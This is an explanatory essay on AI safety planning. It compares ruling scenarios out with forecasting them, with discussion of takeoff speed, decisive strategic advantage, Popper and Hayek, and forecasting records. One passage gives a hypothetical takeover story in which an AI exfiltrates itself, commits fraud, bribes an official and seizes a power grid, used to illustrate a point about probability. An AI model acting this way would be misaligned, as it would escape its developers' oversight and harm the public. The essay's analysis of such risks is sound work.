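# Ruling scenarios out versus predicting them in AI safety strategy

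## What it means to rule a scenario out

OpenAI releases its AI systems step by step and learns from each one how to make the next one safe. This policy depends on the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work about as well as people, will not arrive in one "discontinuous moment". OpenAI used to expect such a moment, but gave up that view in *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025. If the moment comes after all, the lessons from earlier systems may not apply to the system that matters most.

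An exclusion is a claim that a stated kind of event will not happen within a stated period. To rule an event out is to make such a claim or rely on it. A positive forecast is a claim that a stated event will happen, or probably will, within a stated period. Both concern scenarios, which are descriptions of how future events could unfold. Some scenarios are much broader than others. For example, "AI takes over most office work by 2040" covers thousands of more detailed scenarios, each with its own companies, dates and accidents.

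The words "stated kind" and "stated period" matter a lot, but real plans often omit the kind, the period or both. OpenAI does not say how large a jump in ability would count as discontinuous, or until what date it expects smooth progress. A planner who adopts its claim has to specify both, or there will be no agreed way to tell when the claim has failed.

### Fast takeoff, jumps and decisive strategic advantage

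Many AI safety plans rule out at least one of three events, of which fast takeoff is the oldest in the literature. The statistician I. J. Good argued in the mid-1960s that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design still better machines. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) collects the wording from the classic sources, that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", with human intelligence "left far behind". Good gave no time limit for this. He was hardly more exact in a 1959 remark that Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), quotes. He thought the world might pass from having no first-rate machine to having large numbers of them after "only a very short transition period".

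In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a fast takeoff as one that takes "some short temporal interval, such as minutes, hours, or days". He measures from roughly human-level AI to AI vastly beyond the combined intellect of humanity. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of the rival meanings, lists his moderate takeoff as lasting months or years and his slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, had described self-improvement that reaches superintelligence "on a timescale of weeks or less". He measures from "criticality", the point from which an AI's improvements to itself keep setting off further improvements. A three-week takeoff is therefore fast by Yudkowsky's definition but falls between Bostrom's fast and moderate categories.

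Later authors set the limit much further out. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined takeoff speed by economic growth rather than by the machine's abilities. In Christiano's slow takeoff, world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and anything else that reaches a one-year doubling is fast. (Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year; doubling in one means 100%.) In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measured takeoff from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. Davidson gave about a 25% chance that this would take less than a year, conditional on AGI arriving by 2100. Counting only the tasks of AI research lowered the figure to about 10%. Davidson did not think either number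 was robust, but the difference between them comes entirely from the definition.

These authors share a concern with reaction time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes challenges arriving "on a timescale far shorter than what human institutions are designed for". A fast takeoff can be defined as a passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI that is too quick for institutions to respond. Each use of the term then has to state its time limit, since authors set it anywhere from days to a few years. "No takeoff in under a week" is a much weaker claim than "no takeoff in under three years", so it is easier to defend, but it gives almost no support to a plan that needs three years of warning.

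A jump is a large, sudden gain in general AI ability that is out of proportion to the growth in inputs such as computing power and research effort. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for its bearing on AI, uses the related idea of a discontinuity, an advance that pushes some metric well above what past progress would lead one to expect. Grace measures its size by how many years the same advance would have taken at the past rate. The two measures usually agree, but they can differ when inputs surge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites an estimate that the computation behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. Suppose it grew a thousandfold in one year, and abilities rose as much as they normally would with that increase. This would not be a jump, because the gain would be in proportion to inputs, but AI would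 have made about five years of progress in one, since five fourfold increases multiply to about a thousand.

Decisive strategic advantage is Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for one actor (a state, a company or an AI system) to dominate the world. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the lead required depends on the period, since a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. Daniel Kokotajlo points out that a project with such a lead might decline to take over, and might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects. It could therefore be true that nobody will take over the world even though someone will be able to.

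### Why one exclusion does not bring the others with it

People can easily move from one of these claims to the next without noticing. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) paraphrases an argument heard several times, that jumps in technology are very rare, that AI will therefore grow as industry did in the Industrial Revolution, across many projects that trade with and steal from one another, and that therefore no single project will end up dominant. Each "therefore" introduces a separate claim that needs its own support.

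Ruling out a jump in AI abilities relative to inputs does not rule out a fast takeoff. Research effort is one of those inputs, and AI that can do research adds to it. The inputs could therefore grow quickly, and abilities could keep pace with them without any jump. Google DeepMind's plan excludes jumps relative to inputs, but for this reason it explicitly makes no assumption about the speed of progress in calendar time.

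Such a process can be both smooth and very fast. Imagine a quantity that keeps doubling, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before: four years, then two, then one, then six months. The first three doublings take seven years, and all the later ones fit into the eighth, though in practice some limit would stop the process before then. The curve has no break in it. If the quantity is world output, the process passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, since the four-year doubling comes well before the one-year doubling. Yet if human-level AI arrived late in the series and its abilities grew at the same pace, what followed could take days, which is fast by Bostrom's standard. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the same point by comparison with the face of Everest, which is continuous but too dangerous to ski down.

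The distinction bears directly on OpenAI's policy. OpenAI expects AI to start transforming the world within a few years, and says the world after AGI may differ more from today's than today's does from the 1500s. It also counts continuity as a reason for confidence. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, a single-author essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this confusing and suggests that OpenAI may be using "continuous" to mean something like "slow and gradual". OpenAI's text doesn't settle what it meant. But it says one benefit of releasing systems step by step is to "give society time to adapt to changes", and progress without jumps can still be too fast for that.

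Ruling out a fast takeoff does not rule out a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo grants for the sake of argument that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, and asks how long a lead would be needed. From his reading of military history, he thinks a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else in that era could have taken over the world. The equivalent lead would be three years at 10 times the speed and less than four months at 100 times. Gaining it would not require a sudden jump in progress. A project would need to keep its own discoveries private while using everyone else's public ones, so that its lead widened even while the rest of the world combined invented more than it did. It is unclear whether any project could keep its secrets that long, but the argument only requires that this be possible.

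Very fast growth might also happen without a dominant actor. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double within months, but that no one project is likely to get far ahead of the others. A sudden jump in capability need not start a takeoff either. AI might improve greatly all at once, still fall short of human level, and then return to ordinary progress for a decade.

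### Two senses of "ruled out"

"Ruling out" a scenario can mean two things when planners leave it out of a plan. They may believe it is too improbable to matter, and evidence can count for or against that belief. They may also think it is quite possible but choose to leave it out, because nothing they could do now would help or because preparing would take too many resources.

The Manhattan Project is a clear example of ruling a scenario out as a matter of belief. Its scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they ruled this out by theoretical analysis. They were answering a question about physics, and did not consider how hard it would be to prepare for a burning atmosphere.

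Google DeepMind chose to defer planning for superintelligence in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* because nobody yet knows which capabilities such a system would have, or therefore what to defend against. The paper never calls superintelligence too improbable to plan for. Cost can also be a reason to defer a scenario. The paper says that if gains in ability were completely unpredictable, protecting against all of them would become "economically infeasible".

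Strategies often mix prediction with practical reasons for ruling a scenario out. Google DeepMind assumes that developers will go on building AI much as they do now, with learning and search running on ever more computation. It assumes this partly because it believes the present approach is the most plausible route to highly capable AI, and partly as a "matter of pragmatism", since nobody can plan against risks without some basic model of how AI will come about. To its credit, Google DeepMind keeps these reasons separate and admits that a new approach to building AI would make many of its plans inappropriate. Summarizing its position as "assumes no change of paradigm" would omit both the reasons and the caveat.

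Leaving a scenario out of a plan does not change its probability. Suppose a company's plan works 95% of the time in the futures it covers, but the company has set aside a scenario with a 20% chance, in which the plan would fail, because preparing for it was too expensive. The plan then succeeds 76% of the time (0.8 × 0.95). A reader who takes the omission to mean that the scenario will not happen will think the figure is 95%. That reader may well be a government official with money for the precaution the company could not afford.

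The belief that a scenario is unlikely and the choice to set it aside also go out of date for different reasons. New evidence about how AI progresses should reopen the belief, while a cheaper defence, a larger budget or a better understanding of the threat should reopen the choice, even if the odds have not changed. People who forget which kind of exclusion they made will watch for the wrong developments. There is also a temptation, probably a strong one, to let the choice turn into the belief, because a scenario that one can do nothing about is unpleasant to keep in mind and starts to feel unlikely after a few years of being left out of the analysis.

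### Deep uncertainty, and the appeal of a firm "no"

Planners for advanced AI face what decision theorists call deep uncertainty, in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the situation, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. They have nothing like the mortality tables that a life insurer uses to estimate roughly how many of its customers will die next year, which lets it set prices without knowing who they will be.

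People disagree about all of these for AI. Google DeepMind's plan reviews economic work in which William Nordhaus concludes that growth of 20% a year is a century or more away, while Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give about even odds of explosive growth by the end of this century. They disagree about how the economy works, and more data of the usual kind may not settle that soon. Probabilities have changed sharply even within one series of surveys. In 2022, AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2060; a year later, the date was 2047. On values, MIRI's essayist thinks a decent chance of human extinction is reason enough to wait, whereas OpenAI treats the benefits of AI as something to weigh against its risks along the way.

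Robert Lempert of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, has long studied decisions made under deep uncertainty. Experts usually inform policy by making predictions, but Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that predictions made under such uncertainty can often undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions. Some analysts instead use methods such as robust decision making, which tests a plan against many possible futures rather than one best guess.

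Some planners want a firmer basis than a forecast, and ruling a scenario out seems to provide one. It doesn't require them to say when AGI will come, who will build it or how it will work. Someone with no idea of the date may still feel sure that AGI will not arrive overnight. Ruling a scenario out also eliminates many possible futures at once, whereas a forecast picks one and leaves the planner to wonder about the rest. Two core assumptions in Google DeepMind's plan show the appeal. The plan assumes that the timeline to highly capable AI is uncertain, so it does not depend on a date, but it does depend on the assumption that there will be no large jumps in capability.

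Anyone building or judging such a plan therefore needs to know whether exclusions are more reliable than positive forecasts or only seem so. Even a good exclusion can fail, so they also need to know when it is acceptable for a plan to depend on one.

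## Whether negative claims are safer than positive ones

The idea that people can be more certain about what will not happen than about what will has a long history in the philosophy of science. The philosopher Karl Popper and the economist Friedrich Hayek gave it its best-known form. Their arguments are good, but they do not show that phrasing a claim as a denial makes it more reliable.

### The case for an asymmetry

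Popper held that every law of nature forbids something. *Putting Science to Work* (Miller, 2007) quotes Popper's 1944 advice to restate each law as a claim that something cannot happen, like the proverb "You can't carry water in a sieve." The law of conservation of energy becomes "You cannot build a perpetual motion machine." The restatement keeps the law's meaning, because "all As are X" means the same as "no A is not-X".

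In a lecture to engineers, the philosopher David Miller, a former student of Popper's, argued that science helps them almost entirely by letting them work out what to avoid. Engineers know what result they want and are looking for something that would cause it. They can use scientific laws to infer effects from causes, but no rule of logic leads back from a desired effect to a workable cause, so they have to guess. Once they have a guess, however, they may be able to use the laws to show that it will fail. For example, microbiologists who learn that a virus causes the common cold have good reason to rule out all antibiotics as a cure, even if they still have no idea what would work.

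The law of conservation of energy lets us rule out perpetual motion machines without knowing who might try to build one, or when. A precise forecast requires facts about the particular case as well as a law. To predict an eclipse, an astronomer needs the present positions of the sun, earth and moon as well as the law of gravitation. Exclusions therefore have a real advantage when facts are scarce, because some of them are still possible after precise forecasts no longer are.

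Hayek thought that some sciences would never have all the facts they need, because a system such as an economy or an ecosystem has too many interacting parts for anyone to measure them all. A theory of such a system can yield only what he called a pattern prediction, which covers the general features of what will happen. His favourite example was Darwin's theory, which he said describes "merely a general pattern whose detail we can never fill in". Biologists cannot use it to predict which species will live on an island in a million years, but they can use it to rule out a great deal, such as a complex new organ appearing in a single generation.

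Scott Scheall develops this into a scale in *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* (2015), where a theory's "predictive degree" depends on how many events it prohibits. A theory that prohibits nothing has degree 0 and no empirical content, while a prediction that prohibits every possible event except one has degree 1. Pattern predictions fall in between. Missing data lower the degree, which is the problem Hayek emphasised, and Scheall adds that gaps in the theory lower it too. A theory that omits a variable describes only part of the pattern, and one that omits enough variables describes nothing. Some variables matter more than others, so a few important facts may let a researcher exclude more events than many trivial facts would.

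On Scheall's account, people need knowledge to rule things out, and the less they know, the less they can exclude. This counts against a common reason for preferring exclusions, which is that we know too little about AI to forecast it. Deep uncertainty about AI weakens broad exclusions as well as precise forecasts. An unnoticed gap in a theory adds a further danger, because people keep ruling out as much as before even though the theory now supports fewer exclusions.

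### Why saying "no" adds no reliability

Hayek rejected any sharp division between positive and negative claims. His 1955 article "Degrees of Explanation", quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, compares predicting that the moon will be full tomorrow at an exact hour, minute and second with predicting that it will not be full tomorrow. Hayek calls the difference "no more than a distinction of degree", although people tend to count only the first as a real prediction. He says that even a statement that excludes just one conceivable event is "no less a prediction and as such may prove false".

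The moon also shows that a claim's safety depends on how much it leaves open. Full moons come about every 29.5 days, so someone who has never seen a lunar calendar has about a 97% chance of being right in saying that the moon will not be full tomorrow. If the same person picks a random second in the next month as the moment of the full moon, the chance is about one in 2.5 million. But the positive forecast that the moon will be full at some time in the next thirty days is certain to be right, so denying it is certain to be wrong. Negative claims often seem safe because people compare modest denials with very ambitious forecasts.

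If a scenario S has probability p, then "S will not happen" has probability 1 − p, so anyone who asserts one of these probabilities also asserts the other. The usual methods of scoring forecasters score the two forecasts the same way. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives S a 10% chance scores 0.01 if S does not happen (0.1 squared) and 0.81 if it does (0.9 squared). A forecaster who gives "not S" a 90% chance gets the same scores.

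Tom Davidson's estimate of a 25% chance that takeoff would last less than a year is also a 75% forecast that it would last longer or not happen. If two advisers shared this view, one might tell a minister that there is a one in four chance of a very fast takeoff, and the other might say that it is unlikely and the plan can leave it out. The minister would probably prepare differently after each conversation, so it is better to ask for the number before relying on either statement.

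In a simple model, there are twenty equally likely futures, exactly one of which will happen, and a claim excludes some of them. The claim's reliability, meaning its chance of being right, is the share of futures it leaves open. If the claim is right, the information it provides, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of that chance. One bit is what a person learns from the result of a fair coin toss.

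| Futures excluded | Chance that the claim is right | Information if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.07 bits |
| 8 | 60% | 0.74 bits |
| 10 | 50% | 1.00 bit |
| 19 | 5% | 4.32 bits |

Excluding a single future is very safe but gives the listener almost no information. Excluding a class of eight gives about ten times as much information and will be wrong two times in five. The last row excludes nineteen futures, which is the same as predicting the one that remains, so the table has no dividing line between exclusions and positive forecasts.

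According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper held that the more informative a theory is, the less probable it is, and he concluded that scientists should prefer improbable theories because they are open to the hardest tests. This is good advice for researchers, who can drop a theory when it fails and try another, but poor advice for someone whose safety plan depends on the theory and who may not get a second attempt.

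The number of futures in the table matters only because they are equally likely. If one of the twenty had a 40% chance, excluding it would be as risky, and as informative, as excluding eight of the original futures. The number of scenarios a plan rules out therefore doesn't show how much the plan assumes.

Bits also don't measure how much a claim matters. In Hayek's example, learning that there will be no water on a certain journey may be more important to a traveller than almost anything they could learn about what is there. The exclusions in a safety plan can matter in the same way. A claim that rules out one of twenty equally likely futures provides only 0.07 bits, but if the plan leads to catastrophe in that future, the 5% chance that the claim is wrong deserves more attention than everything in the other nineteen.

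### Why refuting one story says little about the rest

Arguments about AI takeover often concern particular stories. Someone might describe an AI that copies itself out of its developer's data centre, makes money by online fraud, and bribes an official, which gives it control of a power grid. A critic replies that banks would detect the fraud within days. The critic may well be right about the fraud, and may conclude that AI takeover is far-fetched.

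The critic has achieved little, because denying a detailed story is an easy way to be right. Such stories are nearly always false, even when the kind of event they describe does happen. Under the conjunction rule, two things together cannot be more probable than either alone, so each detail added to a story lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged. If each of the four steps has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of about 6%. Specifying the country, the bank and the year would reduce this to almost nothing.

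Suppose there are 200 distinct takeover stories, each with a 0.1% probability, and no two can both come true. The chance that one of them will happen is 20%. If a critic completely refutes one, that chance falls to 19.9%. After fifty refutations it is still about 16%, though the critic could easily believe by then that takeover has been ruled out.

A refutation rules out much more when the flaw it identifies is common to every story. If 200 stories all require an AI to operate unnoticed for months, and a critic can show that this is impossible, the critic has ruled out all of them, along with any untold stories that require the same thing. Likewise, a pessimist who finds a flaw in one account of how AI development goes well has not shown that it will go badly, unless all such accounts share that flaw.

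Broad scenarios are hard to rule out. "No AI will take over by any route" is true only if every route fails, so it combines a great many denials. A plan that relies on several exclusions has the same problem. Suppose a planner assumes that there will be no jump in AI abilities, no fast takeoff, and no decisive strategic advantage for anyone, and is 90% confident of each. If the three assumptions are independent, the chance that all of them hold is about 73%. It could be as high as 90% if they tend to fail together, and it is 70% if no two ever fail together. Few people who feel sure of each assumption would say they are only 73% sure of all three.

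### How events test an exclusion

Popper is best known for a different asymmetry, which concerns testing. No number of observations can prove a universal law, because the next case might break it, but one genuine counterexample is enough to refute it. This asymmetry does not give the exclusions in a plan a special status, because they have end dates, while the laws Popper had in mind apply everywhere and for all time. If no fast takeoff has happened by 2040, observers can then confirm the claim that none would happen before that year.

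A claim that no fast takeoff will happen before 2040 can be refuted at any time before then, but it can be confirmed only when the period ends. The reverse is true of a prediction that one will happen. This asymmetry affects when the evidence arrives and does not make either claim more likely to be true. It is still a problem for planners, because an exclusion can look successful for years, and the event that refutes it may be the disaster that the plan left out.

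Many of the events that AI safety plans exclude depend on abilities that earlier AI systems lack, so the fact that they haven't happened yet is weak support for excluding them. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within ten years, spread evenly over the decade. If five years pass without it, the chance that it will happen by the end of the decade falls to about 5%. But if the event can happen only after AI systems can do most AI research, and they can't do that until the ninth year, then eight years without the event provide no evidence, and the chance is still 10%.

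Even a clear counterexample may not settle the matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper accepted that a single conflicting result is never enough by itself to refute a claim, because the observation may be mistaken. Defenders of a claim can also make excuses. In an example from Scheall, people who believe that all swans are white dismiss reports of black swans in Australia by saying that the Australian climate distorts how bird-watchers see colour. Similarly, someone who has ruled out jumps in AI ability could say after a sudden gain that the developer must have secretly used more computing power, or that the gain was too small to count. Either reply might be true, but nobody can tell a fair reply from an excuse without an agreed threshold for a jump.

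### Four kinds of grounds

The reliability of a claim that rules out a scenario depends on the reasons for it, not on its negative wording. These reasons are usually of four kinds, which differ greatly in strength.

Negative claims are strongest when they rest on a physical or mathematical constraint. The standard example is the claim that perpetual motion machines are impossible. Patent examiners do not need to find the fault in each new design, because the law of conservation of energy covers every possible machine, including those nobody has thought of yet, and it has survived tests across all of physics. The weak point is usually in applying the law to a particular case. A wheel that keeps turning for a year breaks no law if it has a power source that the observer missed. The constraint may also be too loose to help. The laws of physics limit how much a computer can compute, but that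 limit supports a safety plan only if it falls below the level of ability at which the danger begins.

One reason to rule out an event is a low base rate, meaning that events of its kind have seldom or never happened. Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year and only a handful end in a fatal crash, so a passenger can sensibly rule out a crash on tomorrow's flight. The base rate is strong evidence here because there are so many flights and tomorrow's will closely resemble yesterday's.

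The fact that something has never happened is much weaker evidence that it won't happen when the record covers fewer cases. If something has not happened in n years, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, puts the chance that it will happen at least once in the next m years at m / (n + m + 1). After fifty years without an occurrence, the chance of at least one in the next ten is 10/61, or about 16%. The formula assumes that the coming years will be like the past ones, and that before seeing the record one had no reason to favour any particular rate. A planner who expects AI to change the conditions that produced the record cannot make the first assumption, and so should trust the record less.

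An exclusion can also rest on a bottleneck, a step that the event requires and that nobody can complete in time. In one of Miller's examples, anyone who wants an oak tree in the garden must plant an acorn many years beforehand. If there is no acorn in the ground today, we can rule out a great oak growing there from seed by next summer. Like a physical law, a bottleneck rules out a whole class of scenarios at once, whatever their details, but only if every route to the event passes through it.

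People often discover a route that avoids a supposed bottleneck. The garden's owner could pay to have a mature oak moved there by truck. Miller also mentions that conception required sexual intercourse until artificial insemination was invented. For most of human history this must have looked like one of the firmest bottlenecks there was. Someone who relies on a bottleneck should therefore be able to explain why there is no other route, including any that people might invent during the period in question.

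The weakest ground for ruling something out is that no one can see how it would happen, because this describes the people making the claim more than it describes the world. Lord Kelvin and Lord Rayleigh both made important contributions to the science of fluids, and both thought that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, while both men were alive. Ernest Rutherford proposed the nuclear theory of the atom, yet he wrote in 1933 that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". The first nuclear reactor ran nine years later. Miller points out that atomic theory had already suggested that the atom held a vast store of energy. The theory did not supply a method for releasing it.

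Popper had a general argument that bears on such cases. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his remark that if human knowledge grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". A critic on Mises Wire, an economics website, replies that this is a trick of definition. A professor could truthfully tell a class that they cannot know the right answers to the questions they don't know the answers to, but that would not show that there are any such questions. The reply is fair, and Popper's remark by itself gives no reason to expect a breakthrough. But someone who rules out an event because nobody can see how it would happen needs a reason to think that no breakthrough will come, not just the absence of a reason to expect one.

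Failure to think of a method is some evidence that none will be found if many capable people have searched hard for a long time and had good reasons to find one. Each serious attempt then counts as one case, roughly as in a base rate. The failure is very weak evidence if hardly anyone has looked, or if those looking all think alike. When machines may soon do the searching, human researchers' failures are a poor guide to what those machines will find.

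When people rule out a scenario only because nobody has worked out how it could happen, their argument often looks like a stronger one, such as an argument from a bottleneck. For example, someone might argue that an AI cannot take off within weeks because progress requires physical experiments, which take months. If asked why progress could not come from better use of existing data, or from thousands of experiments run in parallel, they may have no answer except that nobody has worked out how. Their argument against a fast takeoff is then only as strong as that answer.

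Kelvin, Rayleigh and Rutherford are famous examples partly because they were wrong. Other experts have ruled out inventions that never arrived, and almost nobody remembers those predictions. The three cases show that great experts can rule something out just because they can't imagine it. Estimating how often this happens would require a record of such predictions that includes the correct ones.

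## How often events that were ruled out have happened

Famous mistakes cannot show whether ruling events out fails more often than predicting them, because there are famous mistakes of both kinds. Rutherford wrongly ruled out getting power from atoms. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they could not do most of it. Neither example gives a failure rate, which depends on how many such claims were made. Fifty notorious mistakes in ruling events out might come from a hundred attempts, a failure rate of one in two, or from ten thousand, a rate of one in two hundred.

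To calculate a rate, someone has to record the predictions before anyone knows the outcomes, and then count all of them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this with political and economic experts for about twenty years, starting in 1984.

### Tetlock's experts

Tetlock's study, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*, covered 82,361 predictions by 284 experts. About 15% of the events they thought had little or no chance of happening did happen, and about 27% of the events they called sure things did not. Leonard Mlodinow gives these figures in his New York Times review of *Superforecasting* (2015), a later book by Tetlock and Gardner.

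The format of the experts' questions favored exclusions, which look almost twice as reliable as positive forecasts on these figures. As Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a typical question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the expert divided ten points among them. An expert who ruled out one outcome therefore had two ways to be right, compared with one for an expert who called an outcome certain.

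If the three outcomes are equally likely, someone who rules one out at random will be wrong 33% of the time, and someone who picks one at random as a sure thing will be wrong 67% of the time. The experts were wrong on 15% of their exclusions and 27% of their sure things, which is 0.45 and 0.40 of the error rates from guessing. Compared with guessing, they did about as well with positive predictions as with exclusions, so exclusions appear safer mostly because they are more likely to be right by chance.

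An expert who gives all ten points to one of three outcomes also rules out the other two. If 27 of 100 such predictions fail, then 27 of the 200 excluded outcomes have happened. That is 13.5%, close to the 15% that Tetlock found, so the experts didn't need any special talent for ruling outcomes out to produce the gap between the two failure rates.

The correction is rough because real outcomes are rarely equally likely. If three outcomes occur 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, a guesser who knows this can always rule out the least common and be wrong 20% of the time, or always pick the most common and be wrong 50% of the time. The experts' failure rate is 0.75 times the guesser's for exclusions and 0.54 times the guesser's for sure things, so their exclusions look worse than their sure things.

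The raw 15% still matters to a planner, because roughly one in seven of the events that experts all but dismissed took place. But it does not apply to every exclusion. The economist Bryan Caplan objected, in Collins's summary, that Tetlock asked hard questions and left out absurd answers. Experts were not asked about growth of a million per cent, for example. The 15% is a failure rate for outcomes that a researcher thought plausible enough to list. This probably makes it more relevant to AI safety, where planners mostly exclude things that other informed people expect.

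Tetlock and Gardner report that the experts beat chance most easily on questions one year ahead, and that their accuracy fell close to chance at three to five years. Simple rules that projected the recent past forward did better than the experts.

Collins reports that many experts later claimed to have given higher probabilities than they really had to events that happened, so a planner should ask for the original written figure. He also reports that the wording of a question changed how much the experts ruled out. When Tetlock asked simply whether Canada would break up, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to 1, as they should, but the total rose to 1.58 on average when he divided the same outcomes into detailed stories about elections, referendums and recessions. Some exclusions may therefore feel firm only because nobody has described the scenario in detail, and may weaken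 when somebody does, even without new evidence.

### Borders and nuclear weapons over 25 years

Tetlock also asked small groups about much longer time ranges in 1988 and 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that certain countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also estimated the chance of changes to national borders, including secessions. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last deadline passed in 2022. They had deliberately chosen cases in which change was possible but uncommon. Change happened within 25 years in 12% of the nuclear cases and 23% of the border cases.

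Tetlock and colleagues counted any forecast below 50% as a "no" and any forecast above 50% as a "yes". Their counts allow the same correction for chance. In the table below, the chance rate is how often a forecaster would have failed by giving the same answer to every question, and the ratio is the actual failure rate divided by the chance rate.

| Forecasters and subject | "No" that failed | Chance rate | Ratio | "Yes" that failed | Chance rate | Ratio |
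|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, nuclear status | 2.3% | 8.0% | 0.28 | 22.7% | 92.0% | 0.25 |
| Non-experts, nuclear status | 3.8% | 6.2% | 0.61 | 44.6% | 93.8% | 0.48 |
| Experts, borders | 9.0% | 13.3% | 0.68 | 24.3% | 86.7% | 0.28 |
| Non-experts, borders | 9.6% | 13.6% | 0.71 | 27.2% | 86.4% | 0.31 |

"No" forecasts were wrong far less often than "yes" forecasts in every group, but mainly because change was rare. Relative to chance, "no" forecasts did worse than "yes" forecasts in all four rows. Forecasters presumably said "yes" only when they had a strong reason, which was rare, and said "no" to almost everything else, so this does not prove that people are worse at excluding events than at predicting them.

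The table has other limitations. A "no" could mean a 40% chance, which doesn't rule the event out, although 65% of all the answers were zero. The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed their nuclear status, so the nuclear rows count the same few surprises many times.

A planner also needs to know how many of the changes that did happen had seemed unlikely beforehand. Experts made 152 of these forecasts about border changes that later took place, and 96 of them, or 63%, were below 50%. A government that relied on every "no" from these experts would have been right 91% of the time but unprepared for most of the border changes. The nuclear experts did much better, with only 18 of 69 such forecasts below 50%. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science of building bombs is better defined than the science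 of why borders move, which fits the view that the reliability of ruling something out depends on the reasons for doing so.

Forecasters also tended to underestimate how risk accumulates. If an event has a 10% chance in any five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Most forecasters who gave 10% or more for the first five years gave lower long-range figures than this calculation would produce. A sound judgement that an event is unlikely in the next five years can therefore give little support to a 25-year plan.

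When a rare catastrophe is ruled out and does not happen, it can still be hard to tell whether ruling it out was justified. In 1997 the proliferation experts gave an average chance of 11% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the non-experts gave 18%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. But Tetlock and colleagues point out that we cannot know whether the true risk was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the world would still have had about a 28% chance of going 25 years without nuclear war.

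### AI in the 2022 forecasting tournament

The best record of scored forecasts that ruled out developments in AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist. From June to October 2022, the institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and the trends behind them. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding results in earlier forecasting competitions. Participants earned rewards for accuracy and persuasive argument.

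By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published that September, gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results that then occurred. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

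| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Most planners would feel justified in ignoring a scenario that the best available forecasters put at 2.3%. The superforecasters' four surprises are better evidence of one large error than of four, because all of them depended on how fast AI systems would improve, and anyone who misjudged that would go wrong on all four. Multiplying the four probabilities gives about one in 32,000, but this makes the results look worse than they were by treating the surprises as independent. A plan that relies on ruling out several AI scenarios has the same weakness, since one mistaken belief about the pace of progress could make all of those exclusions wrong.

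These forecasters also overestimated progress in some technologies, including two where ruling out rapid progress would have been correct. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts' was $3.50. It cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The machines removed about 0.01 million.

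Across the 38 questions, individual forecasters did not outperform a rule that nothing would change or a rule that current trends would continue. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about improbable events that did not happen. Ruling everything out therefore scored well on average, but it did badly on AI. In a field that is changing quickly, a good overall record of ruling events out is poor evidence that the next event ruled out will not happen.

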